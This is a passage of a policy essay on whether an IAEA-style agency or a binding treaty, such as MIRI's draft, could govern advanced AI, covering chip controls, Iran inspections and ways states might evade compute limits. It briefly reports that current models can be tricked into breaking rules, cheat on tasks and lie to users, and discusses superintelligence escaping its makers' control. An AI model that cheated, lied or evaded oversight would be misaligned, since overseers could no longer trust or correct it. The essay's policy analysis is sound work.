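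Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of defence technology, made a similar argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe plutonium and enriched uranium as "excludable", because those who have them can keep them from others. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They see no such input for AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved many into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

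Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible, but points out that making one takes a great deal of hardware and power. He projects that the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. He also finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

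In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage likewise thinks inspectors could watch the supply of computing hardware far more easily than the nuclear supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies its key machines, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. This argument is a bit loose because it compares suppliers of one technology with owners of the other. Belfield's figures make the point better because they compare suppliers with suppliers.

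Evidence since then has supported both sides. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip smuggling to be fairly small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's compute, which favours Horowitz and Kahn, but Chinese chipmakers remain far behind Nvidia. Smuggling chips past an export ban also differs from cheating on a treaty, since China never agreed to the ban and no foreign inspector visits its data centres. Still, an agency that tried to register the world's chips would start with hundreds of thousands unaccounted for.

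Chips share some of uranium's useful properties, and trained models share almost none of them.

| | Weapons-usable uranium or plutonium | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No, only manufacture more | Yes, like any other file |
| What gives it away? | Radiation and traces in dust | Power use and heat, if many run together | Very little |
| How long does it stay useful? | Many decades | A few years at the frontier | Until better models appear |
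| How much matters? | 8 kg or 25 kg, fixed by physics | Tens of thousands of chips, fewer as algorithms improve | One copy |

Researchers who favour controlling compute recognise that AI differs from nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who wrote a leading study of compute controls, think chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing a trained model, and such a release could undermine controls on hardware.

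Inspectors could monitor chips in place of uranium, but only until a training run ends. After that, the dangerous object is a file that fits on a few drives, and counting chips doesn't show who has it. The objection that AI is software is therefore weak against a limit on very large training runs, but it still applies to any rule about who may possess a model. An AI agency would have to do most of its work before the model existed, and would then depend on developers to keep the model secure.

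### A technology with too many uses

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and whose most important geopolitical use is a weapon. They expect AI to spread through most of the economy and through armies, often in tools that are not weapons. Governments could control plutonium tightly without giving up much else, but controlling AI as tightly would interfere with banks, hospitals and factories.

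Belfield responds by proposing to control only the very top of the market. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. An agency that monitored only the largest clusters would therefore leave nearly all chip users unaffected.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas that of nuclear weapons is binary. A state either has a bomb or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its strategic position. An AI system becomes more useful the better it works. If free models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business, crime and military work, a cap on the largest training runs will not affect most of the consequential uses of AI.

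As a tool of arms control, an IAEA-style agency might delay the most powerful systems, but it would not keep AI out of drones, intelligence analysis or military logistics, where smaller models are often good enough.

Because AI's value is continuous, an AI agency's accounting would not have to be as exact as the IAEA's, an advantage that Horowitz and Kahn do not mention. An inspector who misses a training run 10% over the limit has probably missed a slightly better model, while one who misses 25 kg of uranium-235 may have missed enough for a bomb. The advantage holds only while small leads stay small. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". If it did, an AI agency would need to be about as accurate as the IAEA. The argument that rivalry rules out a treaty relies on the same forecast of a runaway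 lead.

### Private companies

Governments built the first reactors and bombs, but companies lead in AI. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, the nuclear-policy researcher Ian Stewart considers this a main reason the IAEA is a poor model. Companies can also spread a product very quickly. ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*).

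This is one of the weaker objections. Many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects belong to private or partly private companies, and their governments are responsible for them under the treaty. Belfield thinks that an AI agency could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest developers, and that multinational companies might prefer one set of rules to a dozen. He also discusses a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would instead certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, and each government would regulate its own firms.

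The remaining difficulty is commercial secrecy. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much to protect. Belfield would limit data-centre inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips.

### No agreed account of the danger

Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in June 2023, argues that states will not act together against a global threat until they agree on what it is and that it is credible. Everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima, but he thought nobody had yet established a credible way AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis agreed that month that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and worried that talk of catastrophe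 was drawing attention away from harms already under way.

Belfield replies that the leading governments agree to a remarkable degree that the most advanced AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have reached no consensus about future systems, but expects safety tests to supply evidence. Testers can measure, for instance, how much a model helps a novice to design a pathogen. Stewart and the Chatham House pair wrote in 2023, before governments founded the first AI safety institutes, so their articles are out of date on the evidence. But measuring what a model can do does not settle whether people will lose control of its successors, so governments could accept every test result and still disagree about that risk.

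Nuclear history also suggests that agreement about the danger is not enough. Governments knew in 1945 what an atomic bomb could do, but they took 12 years to found the IAEA and 23 to open the NPT for signature. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, find that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. On this account, the condition Stewart named is necessary for a treaty, but the leading powers must also want the same restriction, which is harder to achieve.

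### The great powers' exemption

The NPT restrained countries that did not have the bomb but let the five that did keep their weapons, and the world's stock of warheads continued to grow into the 1980s. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals, they did it without the IAEA, through bilateral treaties, and checked on each other with satellites, other intelligence and eventually their own inspectors.

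A treaty that copied the NPT faithfully would exempt the United States and China from inspection. For anyone who wants to restrain those two countries, this is the most damaging objection to the IAEA model. They train nearly all of the largest AI models, so they would be the main states to inspect under an AI treaty, and the IAEA has never put a great power in that position.

Washington and Beijing might like such a copy because it would let them continue their own AI development while jointly keeping advanced chips from everyone else. It could well reduce the number of states and groups able to build dangerous systems, but it would not slow the race between the two powers, and other countries would resent it. Belfield expects critics to call his own scheme unfair, as they do the NPT, and thinks chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might chafe at it.

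Belfield does not really answer this objection. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China is angry about export controls, and the West fears Chinese spies. The agency he considers more likely would therefore not inspect China, one of the two countries that matter most. His replies on software and on the IAEA's record may still be sound.

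### What an agency can do about a refusal

The IAEA cannot punish states that break the rules. Mike Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued in 2023 that the model had already failed. Afina and Lewis, who also criticise the analogy, think better of the agency. They call its inspections "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to reverse several violations, though not North Korea's. These judgements are compatible, because an agency can be good at finding violations and still be unable to stop them.

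*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) covers three cases, and only Iran involves the IAEA. The other two, Syria and Russia, concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar design and can send inspectors to a suspect site at 12 hours' notice.

Iran ran a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. After Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, IAEA inspectors confirmed violations and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a negotiated deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States badly weakened the deal in 2018 by leaving it and restoring its own sanctions.

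Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons, and in 2021 the OPCW suspended its membership privileges. Russia, which supported Syria and holds a veto, blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

The United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost a seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil found that the OPCW had opened no official investigation.

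IAEA inspectors did their work in Iran and Syria, but what happened next depended on the great powers. Iran had no veto and no protector willing to use one, so it faced sanctions and negotiated. Syria had the protection of Russia, which has a veto. The United States and China also have vetoes and could use them to block enforcement of an AI treaty. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on the Security Council, not only for an "IAEA for AI".

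Belfield proposes a penalty that the IAEA lacks. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to states that passed the AI agency's inspections. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the threat for long. The penalty should work well against a mid-sized importer, but it would have little effect on the United States, which leads the coalition of suppliers. The United States already denies China the best chips, so the agreement could influence China only by restoring access once inspectors had verified compliance. The United States would then have to give up an advantage it currently wants to keep.

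### Iran since June 2025

Military force has since prevented a planned IAEA inspection in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. That same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing of Iran began that day and made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel started the 12-day campaign, and the United States joined about a week later.

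Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. Grossi told the board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The new war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

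In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, which Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as a set of broad agreements in principle. The two countries soon disagreed about inspections. Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks after signing it and resumed its attacks.

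On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that this was the first such report in 20 years. Two months later the inspectors still had very little access.

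| | Before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enriched to as much as 60% | About 440 kg, which inspectors had verified | No verification since; whereabouts unknown |
| Three working enrichment plants | Open to inspectors | Destroyed or badly damaged; no access |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Open to inspectors | The only site inspected in the latest quarter |

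The last of these facts comes from Grossi's report to the board, as described in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling."

Iran argues that the attacks, and American threats of more, make inspection impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend an obligation when it becomes impossible to perform or when circumstances change fundamentally. He adds that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety and has never reported that Iran diverted "one gram" of material. European governments reply in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that Iran may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances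 and that the agency sees no technical obstacle to returning.

Najafi's argument is reasonable for the weeks when bombs were falling, but weaker for the long intervals between attacks, when the agency said it was ready to return. Still, Iran's fear of what inspections might reveal has some basis. The Associated Press reported that Washington had offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and that Tehran complained to the agency about the risk that others would exploit its data. An AI agency would face the same suspicion, because an attacker could use a register of the largest data centres to choose targets.

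Brundage wrote that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He still favours an "IAEA for AI", but thinks it would not be enough to prevent a crisis. The strikes also deprived the inspectors of most of what they knew. In early June 2025 they could say almost to the kilogram how much of its most dangerous nuclear material Iran held, but since then they have not been able to say where it is. A state that enforced an AI treaty by bombing data centres might learn even less about what survived, because the owner could have copied the models elsewhere beforehand.

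### How fast an agency would have to grow

Advocates of an AI agency often point out that the IAEA was once weak. Belfield notes that its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement under which it now inspects all of a country's nuclear material dates from the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol from 1997, forty years after the agency's founding. Belfield proposes that an AI agency start just as modestly, by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and inspect data centres only much later.

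The IAEA's inspection powers grew over decades, which is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an AI equivalent because no government would accept intrusive inspections today. But the IAEA had decades because bombs stayed difficult to build and the material for them stayed scarce. An AI agency may have less time, because global AI compute has been growing more than threefold each year.

Brundage also thinks that AI inspectors might have much less warning of a violation than nuclear inspectors do. Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" to mean the time between a state's decision to build a bomb and its having one. The 2016 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond. Brundage thinks that for some dangerous steps in AI, such as removing a safety feature that slows down automated research, breakout might take hours or less, although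 the most dangerous steps could take months. The IAEA's monthly check on highly enriched uranium would be far too slow for a breakout that took hours, so an AI agency would need some form of continuous monitoring from the start. He also expects inspectors to manage the ten largest data centres much more easily than the largest thousand.

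## The view that a binding treaty is needed and possible

Advocates of a binding treaty agree with sceptics that states act selfishly. They argue that a selfish state should still want limits, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals. Each state then has a reason to stop its own project, provided the others stop theirs.

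In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, drafted the most detailed treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

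### The argument from shared danger

The argument for a treaty starts from how developers make AI systems. They run a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from those numbers or write in new ones. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues add that users can still trick leading models into breaking their developers' rules, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users. They doubt that companies with these problems will be able to control a system much smarter than people.

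In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. MIRI is far more pessimistic, and its May 2026 *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance is enough to justify a treaty, because regulators already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

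These figures are opinions, and a government would weigh them against the risk of losing to a rival. A president who saw a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 30% chance of Chinese domination might still choose to race. A president who trusted American engineers, but not Chinese ones, to keep control would want to stop only the Chinese project. The argument therefore persuades only leaders who believe that a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but the remark doesn't suggest that he fears the technology.

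Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state in the treaty, with the United States and China using their influence to bring in the rest.

Like Belfield, Miotti thinks the concentrated chip industry would let governments check compliance. He adds that large data centres are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free imagery to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation", but says people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weak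 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their bombs, whereas his ban would have to bind the most powerful states first.

### The campaign for a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write the idea as a treaty. It proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. By autumn 2025, leading AI scientists supported the call for a prohibition, as did political figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

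US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

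The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements, but it would stop American companies even if China did not stop its own. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people. Read literally, this ban could cover models already on sale.

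Some people who have not endorsed the ban support a deal with China. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

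### MIRI's draft: who decides and what they limit

Article I of MIRI's draft forbids members from developing superintelligence, letting anyone in their territory develop it, or allowing work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

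Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the inspections. Its head can change a threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that took most decisions by majority vote. The United States and China are more likely to sign the newer version, but it lets each of them block action against itself.

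Article IV sets the limits on training, and MIRI's May 2026 summary gives the same figures as the full draft. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty.

| Compute used | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, with all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
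| Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, any training | Banned |

These limits are very low. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI used 20 times the maximum to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 existing models over the training limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on the same scale. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could stop people using them. The limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone improving them much.

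MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team chose cautious compute thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. The agreement's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

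The inspectors' power to approve training runs would extend to countries other than the United States and China. Under the newer draft, a French or Indian company planning a mid-sized run would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Under the earlier draft, a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

Under Article V, members have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility and register it. They must then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips and may use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no individuals, but it would cover even one of Nvidia's large GB200 NVL72 servers. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, because it expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to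 find but those below 100 to be quite difficult.

Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories and lets the council cap annual production. Normally, only members could buy chips. Article VII provides for continuous checks on how registered chips are used. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, its owner must switch it off.

The draft has few controls on running existing models, because MIRI judged in August 2025 that those models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty must control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, and that this would require more invasive inspections. A treaty that began in December 2026 would probably need controls on use from its first day.

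### What 16 unregistered chips could do

The limit on clusters and the limits on training work together. If nobody outside the registered facilities has more than 16 H100s, a banned training run should take too long to be worth trying. The draft defines an H100 as a chip that performs 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. If a training run gets 40% of that, 16 chips perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

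They would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. MIRI's own estimate is less reassuring, at 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chips run twice as fast.

MIRI accepts that anyone with 16 chips could therefore exceed the lowest threshold without inspectors noticing. The gap looks bigger for the limit on post-training. Sixteen chips would reach that limit of 10^23 operations in six months at 40% utilisation, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. A small group could take a powerful model whose weights are already public and train it further than the treaty allows.

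Better algorithms would shrink the margin on the main limit too. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then *t* years after the treaty starts, 16 chips could match the original 10^24 model in

5 years ÷ *g*^*t*.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply a fall of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

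| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time on 16 chips after one year | After two years | When the run would fit under 10^22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 20 months | 7 months | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 days | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 4 months | 7 days | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1 month | Half a day | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a cheater would finish soonest by waiting about 19 months for better algorithms and then training for 11, which would take two and a half years in total instead of five. Once the run needed fewer than 10^22 operations, the cheater would not have to report it. The technical body could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers.

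The rates in the table come from an industry that spends heavily on research and publishes much of it, so progress under a treaty should be slower, though it is hard to say by how much. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. MIRI's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, but companies improve data for many permitted purposes, and inspectors would struggle to tell which improvements broke the rules.

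Cheaters might also link several small clusters over the internet. If they linked ten with no loss of efficiency, work that would take one cluster five years would take six months. The draft forbids this, and MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* lists an April 2026 study on how to detect it.

### The limits on research

Because of this erosion, the chip limits depend on Article VIII, which restricts research. The article covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

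Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. Interviews and job records should therefore work well against a large secret project but much less well against a small one.

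MIRI admits that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a treaty limiting only compute would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. A single invention can also equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. If the aim is to stop progress for decades, this argument is convincing, and a government that finds the research ban unacceptable has a strong reason to reject the whole draft.

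Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government dropped its best-known case, against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb worked. A similar law for AI would affect far more people and would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

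### Inspections, violators and outsiders

Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also lets any member ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. In the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 members could order an inspection.

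This is a serious weakness, since these are the two countries most able to cheat. MIRI's draft partly makes up for it by having each country run its own verification with its own intelligence services and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. A refusal would itself be a warning. Still, the draft would give the United States much better evidence about the data centres China had declared than about any it had hidden.

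If a member suspects another of a violation, Article XI gives the accused five days to explain. The council can then demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up chips or call for sanctions. Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" against anyone with credible plans to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. After trying sanctions and similar measures, or immediately in an emergency, the member could sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to publicly explain its reasons and stop once the threat ended. The council would review the action, usually afterwards.

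A treaty cannot bind non-members without their consent, so the draft stretches the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to cover pre-emptive attacks. MIRI defends the article by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and that states would act against such a threat even if the treaty did not mention it. That may be true of a strike on a small country, but nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in China or the United States. Each of those two would be deterred mostly by the prospect of the other returning to the race.

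Under Article XIII, the technical body can test new models to see whether the thresholds need changing. Article XIV lets the United States and China amend the treaty by themselves. Other members can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have to accept amendments they had opposed.

A member can leave under Article XV with 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. MIRI acknowledges that this goes beyond any precedent it could easily find. A superpower leaving because it no longer trusted its rival would be unlikely to give up its chips. As a stronger alternative, MIRI suggests that the United States and China install switches in each other's data centres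 that either country could use to permanently disable the chips.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's two institutions would require much less of the leading powers. His International AI Agency would harmonise national rules without trying to stop development. Governments would start by requiring a risk assessment before any training run above about 10^26 operations, and might later require permission. This threshold is 10,000 times the level at which MIRI's inspectors would step in, and Belfield expects it to rise over time.

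Belfield proposes building the Secure Chips Agreement in stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its sales. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Auditors would then check who had custody of the chips, and chips would later carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location. In the last stage, suppliers would begin refusing large orders from countries that failed the agency's checks. MIRI's Article VI relies on the same incentive.

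All of this would be easier to start because the United States and its allies could begin without China. But allied rules would restrain the United States while China developed AI outside them. Belfield also proposes that the allies eventually train the most advanced models in a joint project. He would leave an agreement with adversaries to the end of that process, whereas MIRI's proposal depends on an agreement between the United States and China from the start.

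### A treaty that waits for evidence

Another approach is to let development continue until tests show that it has become dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty and notes that in many proposals, test results determine whether a developer may keep developing a model or release it. Testers would look for abilities such as hacking, deception, helping people acquire weapons, and spreading without human help.

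A conditional treaty should be easier to sign, because a government that thinks the fears are exaggerated would expect never to have to stop, while one that shares them would have a procedure ready. Much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts proposals in which governments must show that a model is dangerous with one in which developers must supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Doubtful cases would go ahead under the first rule and stop under the second. Most cases involving novel systems may be doubtful, so this choice could matter more than any numerical limit in the treaty.

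Safety tests are a weak basis for deciding when to pause AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that researchers generally regard such testing as an immature science, and that no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. For that reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a pause should depend on a compute threshold. They would use tests only to adjust the threshold, lowering it when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. This seems a better use of tests, since comparing two models is easier than proving one safe.

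MIRI objects that by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or use it to speed up research. Scher and colleagues add that waiting allows more chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. The conditional approach therefore works only if warning signs appear well before it is too late to act, which nobody can currently guarantee.

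| | MIRI's draft | Belfield's institutions | Conditional treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Make advanced development safer | Stop development if it proves dangerous |
| What brings the rules into play | Training above 10^22 operations | Training above about 10^26 operations | Test results |
| Main incentive to join | Assurance that rivals have stopped; access to chips | Access to chips | No halt unless the evidence demands one |
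| Main weakness | Two rivals must both accept a severe halt | Probably leaves China out | The evidence may come too late |

### Concentrated power, lost benefits and missing political will

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China a say over large-scale AI training everywhere, along with lists of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, possibly a group of one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. This reply assumes that somebody can control a superintelligence, but MIRI's main argument is that nobody yet knows how to build one that can be controlled. It is a fallback argument for readers who think MIRI is wrong about control, and it does little to reassure a country that trusts neither Washington nor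 Beijing.

A halt would also delay any good the banned systems might do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this is why most proposals for broad limits plan to lift them eventually. MIRI's conditions for lifting the limits include a research field with years of success at making AI do what people intend, strong protection against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. Under the draft, the halt would end only when both the United States and China agreed to end it, so either could prolong it.

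Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. This may be the biggest drawback for Washington, since current American policy is meant to protect that lead.

MIRI wrote in its 2025 draft that the political will to sign a treaty did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version of the paper, published that July. In its summary, however, MIRI argues that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that an alarming accident, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could quickly change governments' minds.

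It also sets out smaller steps for the meantime. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 that signal a willingness to discuss global AI governance. Those statements are evidence against the claim that Beijing would never talk, but discussing governance is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors approve Chinese training runs.

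## The view that narrower arrangements are the realistic aim

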